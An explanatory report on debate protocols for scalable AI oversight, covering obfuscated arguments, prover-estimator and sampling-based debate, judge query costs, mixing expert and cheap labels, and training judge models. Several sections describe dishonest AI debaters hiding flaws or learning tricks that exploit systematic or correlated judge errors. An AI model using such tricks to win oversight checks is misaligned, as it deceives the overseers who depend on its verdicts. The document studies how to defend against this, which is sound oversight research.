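### Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

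In a recursive debate, such as the prime-counting example of 2018, Alice keeps splitting her claim into sub-claims, and the debaters pursue only one at each level until a person can judge what remains. They never have to write out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a large software change. Bob claims that a function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob objects to one call to a library, Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge only has to check which version is installed.

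Recursion has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into sub-claims so that at least one must be false, but nobody can work out which. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two very large primes. Bob can quickly prove her wrong with a test that doesn't reveal the factors. Alice then divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find it he would have to factor the number, which is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty. He can only guess, and Alice wins if he picks the wrong interval.

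In the new protocol, which the team first released in 2025, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He only has to give reasonable probabilities:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim.
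5. At the lowest level, a person answers the remaining question. Alice gains if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

Suppose that one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice has to pick one, and it is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she does the same at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice can gain very little this way, so obfuscation is no longer worthwhile.

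Alice also earns rewards along the way by spotting inconsistencies between Bob's estimates for the sub-claims and his earlier estimate for the claim they support. These rewards grow at each level because otherwise Bob could lie at first and switch to honest estimates just before the human check, and the penalty for switching might be smaller than his gain from lying.

The same rule can also hurt honest arguments. Suppose Alice's claim is true and depends on ten sub-claims, all of them true. Bob can again give each a 90% probability while suggesting that one of them is probably false. Each estimate is only ten points too low, but together they cast doubt on her claim. Bob could give the same estimates if Alice were hiding a flaw.

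The protocol can therefore protect only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that its conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. A claim supported by two thirds of the studies on a drug has ρ = 4, because at least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. A claim that needs all of its q sub-claims to be true has ρ = q. The July 2026 version of the preprint corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong.

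When Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is true. This makes the protocol safe but less useful where everything depends on one step, as in a mathematical proof or the contract with the misplaced comma. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

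The guarantee also holds only on average. If Bob adapts well to Alice's strategy, training pushes her towards correct answers on all but a small share of questions, but she may still win with a wrong answer on some of those. Bob may also need too much computation. In the proof, the amount grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and a 90-digit number for 99. A trained model might need much less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

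### How many bits the judge must read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues ask how much of a debate a judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the debate and the original input together, that a judge must read so that the honest side can always force the right verdict. This measure counts only what the judge reads, and the debate itself can be as long as the debaters like.

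Their main tool is cross-examination, the method behind the basic 2023 protocol. They apply it to a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each take two bits and output one. Any computation with inputs of a fixed length can be written as a circuit. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs or accepts her work. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob chose, the output Alice gave for it, and its two inputs, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs.

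To single out one gate among s takes log₂(s) bits, and checking it takes three more, so the judge reads at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. For a circuit with a million gates, log₂(s) is about 20 and the total is about 23 bits. A circuit a thousand times larger adds only ten more. Alice writes a million gate values, and Bob has to search through them, but the judge's share hardly grows.

For shallow circuits, another method can work better. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow until they reach a single bit of the original data. The judge reads every choice and then that bit. The judge therefore reads one more bit than the circuit's depth (the number of gates on its longest path), which makes the method efficient only for short chains of reasoning.

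Cross-examination can also be applied to the judge's own reasoning. If reaching a verdict would normally require a long calculation, Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to an error in it. The judge then checks one step instead of doing the whole calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this argument to prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE, which Irving and colleagues linked to debate in 2018, by allowing a reasonably short hint that can depend only on the input's length.

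The judge can't read many fewer bits than this. The value of each bit the judge reads determines which of two places they read next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least log₂(n) bits, or 20 for a million-bit input. Letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most three bits, even if the judge is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

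Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bound on how many bits the judge must query depends on the size of the circuit that Alice has to write out. For an input of a million bits, the bound is 43 bits if the circuit's size grows with the square of the input length, and 63 if it grows with the cube. Their conclusion that such an input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, is therefore a little optimistic, though all of these numbers are tiny compared with the length of the debate.

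The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. This hardly matters for a million gates, because an ordinary computer can recalculate every gate and find the mistake, but then the judge could use the same computer and skip the debate. Debate is most useful when the computation is too large to repeat or when some steps need human judgement. In the first case, obfuscated arguments can return. In the second, the count of bits leaves out the hardest part of the judge's work, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the cost of human value judgements as an open problem.

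### Checking a sample of the argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for recursive debate. It covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but Bob no longer has to estimate a probability for every sub-claim. Instead, he picks sub-claims at random, in a way that makes lies hard to hide.

Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support her claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do both, so she has lied about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which papers are suspect. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a lie, or just over one in four. His chance of finding at least one lie rises to at least 90% after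 eight independent picks and at least 99% after 16.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single lie could change the result, and Bob has a one in 50 chance of finding it with one pick. Li and colleagues therefore let him object that the argument is too sensitive. If he is right, Alice loses at once, so she has to find an argument with more room for error.

The sensitivity measure ρ, called fractional block sensitivity, extends this idea to any rule for combining sub-claims. Some sets of Alice's answers would change her conclusion if every answer in the set were wrong. Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities chosen to maximize his guaranteed chance of hitting whichever of these sets contains her lies. That chance is 1/ρ. For the two-thirds majority, ρ is about 4, and for a claim that needs all 99 sub-claims to be true, it is 99. In prover-estimator debate,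 ρ is the stability constant.

The full protocol repeats the procedure through d levels:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. Her answers have to support the claim under a rule that both sides accepted at the start.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the argument. If it is above the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random with the probabilities he has calculated, and it becomes the current claim.
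4. At the lowest level, a person answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches theirs.

If Alice's original claim is false, each random choice moves the debate to another false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. After d levels, the person at the bottom therefore catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, which is one in 64 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. With 99 sub-claims at each level, the complete argument has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. An exhaustive check would need an answer to every one of them, while random checking needs on the order of 64 runs.

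Sixty-four runs give about a 64% chance of catching a lie, and raising that to 95% takes 191 runs. The saving disappears if the claim depends on every sub-claim being true, because then ρ is 99 and ρ^d is again 970,299.

Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate offers a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average and depends on Bob adapting to Alice. Li and colleagues expect that the stronger guarantee would also make training more stable. Alice must still be able to answer all of her own sub-claims, so an honest debater who knows the conclusion but can't defend its parts may lose.

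### Who asks the questions

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, anyone who wants to be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε has to ask at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 5% chance of error, that is 58.

This limit counts the questions that Bob and the judge ask between them, but a person doesn't have to answer all 58. Bob might search the argument himself, using his own predictions of what people would say, and bring only the most promising flaw to the judge. A person would then answer a single question. If Bob's predictions are poor, people may have to answer at the end of every run, which would raise the number of questions they answer towards 58.

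Doubly-efficient debate is at one extreme of this trade-off. Li and colleagues note that on the same problem it would need only one question for the judge, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 possibilities. The newer protocol greatly reduces the debaters' work. Whether it also reduces the judge's work depends on who answers the questions.

The table applies this to one debated claim with three levels of 99 sub-claims and ρ = 4. The assumed expert takes two minutes to answer a small question, about as long as *KoBLEX*'s legal experts needed for a short item, and earns $100 an hour.

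| Method | Expert answers | Expert time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts check every question at the bottom | 970,299 | 32,343 hours | $3.2 million |
| Random checking, with an expert answering in every run, for a 95% chance of catching a lie | 191 | 6.4 hours | $637 |
| Bob searches using his own predictions, and an expert checks the flaw he reports | 1 | 2 minutes | $3.33 |

Which option is cheapest depends most on what the debaters already know. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that their model may overestimate AI systems' skill by assuming that they can predict human answers very accurately. A developer may need many expert answers to teach a debater how experts judge questions in a specialised field. The protocols' counts exclude these answers, but the developer still has to pay for them.

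The limit applies to protocols that treat human judgement as a black box. Stronger protocols exist for computations whose code can be inspected, but nobody can inspect the code of a human mind. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) propose protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge without an opponent. They object that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. One of their protocols requires that the result stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers is wrong. Li and colleagues show that this requirement is a special case of their own condition of limited sensitivity. This protocol therefore still needs stable arguments, but another replaces stability with a strict algebraic condition on the oracle.

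### From questions to expert hours

These results mainly reduce t in the cost formula, the time an expert spends on one verdict. Spot-checks instead save time by having experts review only a sample of finished verdicts. If experts gave one two-minute answer per verdict instead of reading for 15 minutes, the cost of the hypothetical run of 50,000 debates would fall from $1.25 million to about $167,000.

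But the theorems don't limit N, the number of debates training needs, and a protocol that lowers t can raise N. Suppose Bob picks sub-claims at random and an expert answers one question at the end of each debate. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a lying Alice may lose only one debate in 64, so most of the expert's answers give her no reason to stop lying. Catching her once would take 64 answers on average, or just over two hours of expert time. A judge who spends 15 minutes reading a whole debate and is right 84% of the time, as in New York, would catch her after about 18 minutes on average.

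This comparison favours full reading because it assumes a judge could settle an argument with 970,299 parts in 15 minutes, which no one could. It also leaves out an advantage that random checking has over the New York judges: it never punishes an honest Alice as long as the human answers are right. Still, a developer who looks only at minutes per verdict could choose the more expensive protocol.

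*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes a similar calculation for training. If Bob picks sub-claims blindly from q options at each of d levels, he needs about q^d debates to catch a single flaw. Prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after a number of debates proportional to ρ^d. For stable arguments this is far fewer debates, but each one still ends with a human answer.

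The bit count is an even worse measure of the judge's time. Twenty-three bits are less than three characters of ordinary text, while one round of a New York debate had about 1,300 characters. The judge of a circuit needs so few bits because each gate follows a rule that everyone knows. An expert asked whether a study has a serious methodological flaw has to read at least part of the study and understand what it was trying to measure, which could take half an hour even though the theory counts it as one question.

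Some questions become easy when debaters narrow them down, but others can't be separated from their context. Checking which version of a library is installed takes a minute and doesn't require understanding the whole program. Whether a contract clause is fair, however, may depend on the rest of the contract, and a doctor may need a patient's full history to judge one treatment decision. How much debate reduces experts' work in practice depends on how often their questions can be narrowed, which researchers could measure by timing experts on questions from real debates. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists as an open question whether debates between language models reduce the judge's work as predicted.

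The oracle's answer also depends only on the question, not on the order of the arguments or the debaters' confidence and writing style, all of which may affect human judges. The random oracle of 2023 models disagreement between people as noise, so it doesn't cover consistent mistakes, which asking more people can't average out.

Short checks may even make such mistakes easier to exploit. Suppose Alice writes out a million correct steps, and experts would wrongly reject 1% of them. A judge who checked a random step would be wrong only 1% of the time. But Bob chooses which step is checked, and if he is dishonest, he has 10,000 steps that could win him the debate. In slides on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say future work should address the danger that debaters may exploit questions people systematically get wrong. Their paper leaves open whether any debate protocol can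 still guarantee the right result when the oracle answers some questions incorrectly.

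## Buying a mix of expert and cheap labels: the EleutherAI experiment of 2024

Shorter checks lower t in the cost formula. A developer can also lower f, the share of debates that an expert judges, by buying cheap labels for the rest. Mallen and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, measured how best to divide a fixed budget between cheap labels and expert ones. They trained a model to answer yes-or-no questions, without any debates, so their results are most relevant to training a judge model, which also learns to choose between two verdicts.

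### Two labellers and a fictitious dollar

The cheap labeller was Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model being trained was Llama-3 8B, which is sixteen times larger. The datasets' correct answers stood in for expert labels. An expert label cost $1 and a cheap one $0.10. These dollars are notional, because Mallen and Belrose have in mind tasks where a good label costs far more than one real dollar.

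The questions came from standard language benchmarks on topics such as everyday situations, social behaviour and school science. Each question has two possible labels, so guessing scores 50%. Mallen and Belrose first trained Llama on the cheap labels until it stopped improving on a validation set, then on expert labels for different questions. If the whole budget went on one kind of label, they skipped the other stage. The validation labels also counted towards the budget.

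In the hypothetical run of 50,000 debates, an expert verdict costs $25. Each fictitious dollar therefore corresponds to $25, and a cheap verdict costs $2.50, a little less than Carro and colleagues would have paid a lay judge for a ten-minute session.

The budgets leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct answers that Mallen and Belrose used to train Qwen before it labelled anything. At $1 each, these answers would cost $8,000, nearly twice the largest budget in their main results. A developer who already had 8,000 expert labels would do better to train the large model on them directly. The ten-cent price therefore suits a labeller who learned the task at someone else's expense, such as a graduate in the subject, or a model that needs only a prompt.

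### Three regimes

If a cheap label is right 80% of the time and its errors are random, it carries about 0.28 bits of information, compared with one bit for a label that is always right. A dollar buys either ten cheap labels, which carry about 2.8 bits in total, or one expert label, which carries one bit, so the cheap labels are the better purchase at first.

Their advantage shrinks as the model learns. Once Llama has absorbed most of what the cheap labels can teach, the next dollar's worth adds little, and an expert label that corrects a remaining mistake is worth more. If the budget is large enough to train the model fully on expert labels, the first stage is no longer needed. Averaged over five tasks, this produced three regimes:

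- **Up to $64**, the best strategy was to buy only cheap labels. Mallen and Belrose call this regime quantity-dominant.
- **From $256 to $512**, a mix was best. The budget could buy enough cheap labels for their benefit to level off, but not enough expert labels to finish the job alone.
- **From $1,024**, the best strategy was to buy only expert labels. This is the quality-dominant regime.

At $25 a verdict, these boundaries correspond to $1,600, $6,400 to $12,800, and $25,600.

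The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three of the tasks. The percentage in brackets is the share of cheap labels in the best mix.

| Budget | Cheap labels, then expert labels | With a two-example prompt | With uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% (100%) | 63% (100%) | 60% (100%) |
| $65 | 70% (100%) | 75% (100%) | 70% (100%) |
| $257 | 77% (90%) | 77% (90%) | 79% (90%) |
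| $1,025 | 82% (30%) | 84% (30%) | 82% (90%) |
| $4,097 | 87% (0%) | 88% (0%) | 87% (0%) |

The percentages in each mix are shares of the number of labels, not of the budget. At $257, a mix with 90% cheap labels contains about 1,220 cheap labels and 135 expert ones, so just over half the budget still goes to experts. At $1,025, a 30% share of cheap labels uses only about 4% of the budget, so this result is more consistent with the rule of buying only expert labels than it first appears.

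The experiment also doesn't identify a single best mix. With uncertainty sampling, a method for choosing which questions the experts label, a $1,025 budget gave the same 82% when 90% of the labels were cheap. If both mixes used the full budget, this one needed about 540 expert labels instead of 980. A developer who is short of experts rather than money would prefer it, although differences of one or two points are within the experiment's margin of error.

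### What the cheap label costs

The regimes depend on the price ratio. When Mallen and Belrose raised the price of a cheap label to $0.50, accuracy at $257 fell from 77% to 63%. Lowering it to $0.01 helped only at small budgets. In a variant of the method that rewards the model for confident predictions, the lower price raised accuracy at $65 from 69% to 75% but made no difference at $257 or above, where the quality of the cheap labels limited accuracy more than their number did.

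Real price ratios vary widely. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compares sources of labels for opinions in text, estimates $0.36 per example for a leading commercial model and at most $0.0025 for a self-hosted model. Three crowdworkers together cost £0.41 per example. If judging a debate with either model cost the same as labelling an example, the price of one $25 expert verdict would buy about 70 verdicts from the commercial model or at least 10,000 from the self-hosted one.

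Cheap labels can end up costing more than expensive ones if much of the work is unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, reports nominal costs of $40.98 per 100 examples for crowdworkers and $68.75 for local students. But the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers. Unless the nominal price already allows for this, 100 usable examples from crowdworkers cost about $93. The students were also more accurate.

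Theory also gives a reason to mix expert and cheap labels. Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, study a model that learns useful features from many weak labels, then uses those features to learn from n strong labels. With strong labels alone, the avoidable error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many labels. With enough weak labels, it can shrink almost in proportion to 1/n, so halving it takes about twice as many strong labels.

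The number of cheap labels needed for the faster rate can grow with the square of the number of expert labels. Ignoring constants, 1,000 expert labels would call for about a million cheap ones. At ten cents each, the cheap labels would cost a hundred times as much as the expert ones. The faster rate is therefore affordable only if cheap labels are almost free, as they are when a model supplies them. It also requires that the features that predict the cheap labels help predict the expert ones. A model that learns from lay verdicts which debater sounds more assured may learn little that helps it predict a specialist's verdict.

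### Prompts and uncertain questions

The two-example prompt puts two labelled examples before every question, in both training and testing. At $65, it raised accuracy by five points, which is most of the gain the basic method got from spending four times as much. It made no difference at $257 and added one or two points at larger budgets. The quality of the examples' labels hardly affected the result, so cheap labels can be used. Mallen and Belrose think the prompt works by making the model's existing knowledge of the task easier to use. Prompting without training reached only 58% accuracy.

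Uncertainty sampling is a form of active learning, in which the current model determines which items people label next. After the first stage, the model gives a probability for each unlabelled question, and the experts label the questions whose probabilities are closest to 50%. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. The gain was small, with standard deviations of one and two points over three training runs, and it disappeared at larger budgets.

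The experts must work between the two stages, so training stops until they finish. Someone must also search the pool for uncertain questions, which may add to the cost. These pauses would set back debate training less than ordinary training, because debate training needs new expert verdicts throughout the run anyway.

*From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, describes a related method called AcTune. People label the items where the model's predictions are uncertain, and the model trains on its own predictions for the rest. This avoids paying for cheap labels, but the model also trains on any confident mistakes it makes.

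### Larger models and easy tasks

Mallen and Belrose repeated the two-stage training on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many academic subjects, with cheap labels that were right 70.2% of the time. Training on 256 or even 1,024 expert labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but the same numbers brought out most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B, a model about nine times larger. Cheap labels were never worth buying for GPT-4o-mini, which reached 92% with ten expert labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts.

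If this pattern holds, expert labels become a better purchase as models improve. A developer might then want far fewer verdicts and pay more for each, for example by paying a specialist to spend two hours on a debate instead of 15 minutes. But Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that the evidence is weak. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini to follow instructions, and it kept its original output layer, while the Llama models had to learn a new one. These advantages may explain GPT-4o-mini's result more than its size does.

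The tasks also favour small budgets. Mallen and Belrose describe their subject as elicitation, which means getting a model to output knowledge it already has. After a few dozen examples, the models often answered unrelated questions correctly, so the examples can hardly have taught them the facts. If a model lacks the knowledge to judge whether a new drug combination is safe, training has to supply that knowledge as well as the habit of using it in answers, and that may take many more labels.

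The experiment also used no human labellers. A small model's errors may not resemble those of a tired graduate, and human experts hesitate and disagree with each other in ways that an answer key does not capture. A closer test would use human labellers and difficult tasks with many steps, on which the judge has to compare two attempts. It would also compare models of several sizes that had received the same training. Until someone runs that test, the three regimes are a better guide than the budgets at which they begin.

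Which labels are best to buy also depends on how accurate the cheap ones are. When Mallen and Belrose replaced the 0.5-billion-parameter labeller with a 4-billion-parameter version, cheap labels worked better on their own and the advantage of mixing shrank. Debate could have the same effect if it makes cheap labels more accurate.

### Sending each item to a person or a machine

In the basic method, experts label questions drawn at random. Routing instead sends each item to whichever labeller suits it. The clearest measurement comes from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, who studied choices between two model outputs:

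1. GPT-4o picks the better output in every pair.
2. A reward model learns from these choices. It then scores both outputs in each pair, and Xu and colleagues rank the pairs by how far the chosen output leads the rejected one.
3. Pairs with a large lead are probably labelled correctly, and the method keeps them. At the very bottom, where the reward model clearly prefers the rejected output, the method reverses the label. People label the doubtful pairs just above these.
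4. A new reward model learns from the kept pairs and the human labels, and the process repeats.

When people labelled 6% of HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot replies, the reward model's accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. Labelling 7% of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen items improved accuracy only marginally. Per human label, routing raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

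In the hypothetical run, a 6% share would mean 3,000 expert verdicts costing $75,000, compared with $1.25 million for expert verdicts on every debate. Collecting the human labels in two batches worked about as well as using smaller batches, while a single batch was up to 4.2 points worse, so a panel might need to meet only twice.

Most of the gain depended on how the training used the human labels. Xu and colleagues repeated each human label four times and left out many doubtful AI labels. Without these two steps, accuracy on the chatbot data after five rounds was 75.8% instead of 87.7%, almost no better than with no human labels. A few expert labels can easily have little effect among thousands of cheap ones. Repeating each human label eight times was also worse than repeating it four times, probably because the model began to memorise them.

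Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the finished labels. On the chatbot data, the resulting model's replies beat those of the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a model trained entirely on human labels. Another AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these comparisons. The filtered labels may be cleaner than the human ones, as Xu and colleagues believe, or they may just be closer to the choices an AI judge makes. The human labels came from existing datasets of everyday preferences, so the experiment doesn't measure how well experts would label a stream of unusually difficult cases.

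Other routing methods differ mainly in how they find the doubtful items. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) sends experts the items a model is least certain about and guarantees, with high probability, that only a small share of the final labels are wrong. *HyPAC* (2026) adds a slower model that reasons at length as a middle tier between a fast model and a person. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a stronger model as the second labeller, and routing by uncertainty again beats random routing for the same number of calls to that model.

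*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also tests the reward model on pairs that people have checked, then looks for new pairs similar to the ones the model got wrong. This approach would help debate because it can catch mistakes that the model makes with full confidence, but it works only if experts have already labelled at least one example of each kind of mistake.

### Experts and non-experts on the same project

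Evidence from projects that combine real experts and real non-experts is thinner, and no one appears to have repeated the EleutherAI experiment with human labellers at both prices. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a project that split the work of classifying online posts about substance use between specialists and crowdworkers. Four specialists, paid $20 an hour, labelled 600 posts. The researchers used these labels for evaluation and to coach the crowdworkers, who received explanations when they disagreed with the specialists. Three coached crowdworkers then labelled each post in a larger set, which included 1,936 posts for training. The specialists agreed with each other only moderately, and almost a quarter of their posts (145 of 600) were unusable because they had no majority label.

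In medicine, lay labels can differ so much from expert ones that no ordinary discount makes them worth buying. For *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians reviewed 7,034 pairs of AI answers to medical questions after ordinary users had compared them. Three physicians judged each pair, and they matched the users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. If the physicians' view is the target and the mismatches are random, a label that matches 62% of the time carries about 0.04 bits of information, so it would take about 24 such labels to replace one from a physician. Even at a tenth of the price per label, lay labels would cost more for the same information.

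Even 24 might not be enough, because *ClinAlign* attributes the mismatches to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences.

*Evaluating Interactive 2D Visualization as a Sample Selection Strategy* (Vaaras, Airaksinen and Räsänen, 2026) compared three ways of choosing what to label on a fixed budget: picking recordings at random, using an algorithm that picks the recording least like those already labelled, and letting annotators explore a visual map of the data and choose for themselves. The study used twelve annotators, and the tasks were to classify infants' movements from wearable sensors and emotion in speech recorded in a neonatal ward. "Experts" were people who had labelled similar data before.

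Using the map produced the best models when the researchers combined everyone's labels. For models trained on one person's labels, the best method depended on the task. Random selection was the safest choice when the number of annotators or their expertise was uncertain. Vaaras and colleagues point out that nearly all earlier studies of active learning reused existing labels to simulate the annotator. Real experts can tire of seeing only the hardest cases, so uncertainty sampling may save less with them than in simulations.

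Developers don't always know which of their annotators are reliable. *REALM* (2026) trains a model while inferring each annotator's expertise from the labels. On three real crowdsourced datasets with annotators of mixed ability, it beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average. Developers who have expert labels for some of their data can check reliability directly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses those labels to test whether a model or a non-expert person matches the expert more closely and should therefore label the rest.

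### Mistakes that debaters can find

All these methods label a fixed collection of items, whereas debaters adapt to the judge's mistakes. A judge might have a measured accuracy of 80% when training starts. If its errors are random, a dishonest debater can do nothing to cause them. But if the judge is always wrong about one kind of argument, which initially appears in 20% of debates, a debater can learn to use that argument every time, and the judge's accuracy falls as the debaters improve.

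The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the same distinction for human judges. Irving comments that systematic human bias can make the result unsafe even if judges evaluate every branch of the argument, and even before any problems from training. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* that people's biases lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight.

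Using several cheap AI judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies a standard formula for correlated votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges, r is the average correlation between their errors, and n_eff is the number of independent judges who would be equally informative. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n_eff is 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole set. In about half of these unanimous mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction that wasn't there. A debater judged by such a panel could learn to accuse the opponent of contradicting themselves.

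Buying judges from different companies may not stop them from making the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one, and that more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging can remove individual judges' errors, but not errors they all share.

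The debaters may also share the judge's misconceptions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves. A debater defending such an answer starts with an advantage, and the opponent may not know what to object to.

Shared errors also weaken routing, because they often come with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling sends an expert the debates that the cheap judge finds difficult, but a successful trick makes a debate look easy. A more expensive AI judge may not catch the trick either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares models built for grading with general language models, and the general models repeated nearly all of one grader's confident errors. Sending difficult items from that grader to the general models therefore gained little.

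Experts can catch such errors if some of their verdicts go to debates that the cheap judge considers settled, but a small random share won't make dishonesty unprofitable on its own. Suppose an argument always fools the cheap judge and never fools an expert, and experts judge a random share f of the debates. Against an honest opponent, a debater who uses the argument receives an average reward of

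(1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f

With experts judging 6% of debates, the argument's average reward is 0.88, and it turns negative only when experts judge more than half. The developer could instead give expert verdicts more weight. At 6%, each would have to count nearly 16 times as much as a cheap verdict to bring the average reward down to zero. An occasional expert mistake would then be very harmful, and training would become less stable because so much of the reward would depend on a few verdicts.

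Even the experts' verdicts may be biased, and *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that mixing two biased sources generally can't produce an estimate that converges on the truth. A shared error may also grow during training, as the debaters learn to provoke it more often. But the calculation above is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes an expert verdict affects only the debate it decides. If a judge model can learn from that verdict to recognise the same trick in other debates, a much smaller share of expert verdicts could be enough.

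## Training a judge model to stand in for human judges

A human verdict used to train a judge model can be far more valuable than one that only decides a single debate, because it affects every debate the model later decides. Irving and colleagues relied on this in 2018 when they proposed having a judge model decide most debates in place of people.

The cost of human judging then stops growing with the length of the run. If experts give n verdicts to train the judge model and m more to test it, the bill is

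C = (n + m) × t × w

The cost of expert verdicts no longer depends on the number of debates, N. At $25 a verdict, 2,000 expert verdicts cost $50,000, whether the judge model decides 50,000 debates or a million.

This works only under four assumptions:

1. Judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the judge model can be less capable than the debaters. Go is an extreme case, because a program that can only count the final score is a perfect judge of players it could never beat.
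2. An easier task takes less data to learn, so a modest number of human verdicts is enough.
3. The judge model decides debates as people would. Irving and colleagues suggest measuring this by showing the same debates to both.
4. The judge model stays accurate while the debaters learn new arguments. Otherwise people have to keep supplying verdicts, and the bill grows with the run again.

### A judge trained on 1,611 human verdicts

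In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) put the proposal into practice at New York University. They used the same kind of questions as the university's 2023 human debates, and the judge again saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater gave two speeches.

The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo after extra training on human verdicts. The unmodified model made a poor source of rewards. It was overconfident, and in consultancies it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half of the time. The team trained it in four steps:

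1. They collected transcripts of 851 debates and 760 consultancies from two earlier experiments, the New York one and Khan and colleagues' study of AI debaters.
2. They labelled each transcript with the human judge's verdict and confidence, not with the correct answer. About 10% of these verdicts may be wrong.
3. They trained GPT-4-Turbo to output the same verdict and confidence.
4. To get a probability from the trained judge, they ignored the percentage it wrote and used the probability it assigned to each debater's name, which was better calibrated.

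All of the labels were therefore human verdicts, but they came from people who had not read the stories, so this was distillation of lay judgement. (A later grader for mathematical proofs did learn from experts' scores, but it doesn't judge debates.)

samarnesen (2024), in *NYU Debate Training Update*, reported what the human verdicts had achieved at an earlier stage of the project, when each debater gave only one speech. They raised the judge's accuracy from 69% to 74%. The judge's Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes, fell from 0.29 to 0.17. A judge who always answers "50%" scores 0.25, so the untrained model's probabilities had been worse than no opinion at all.

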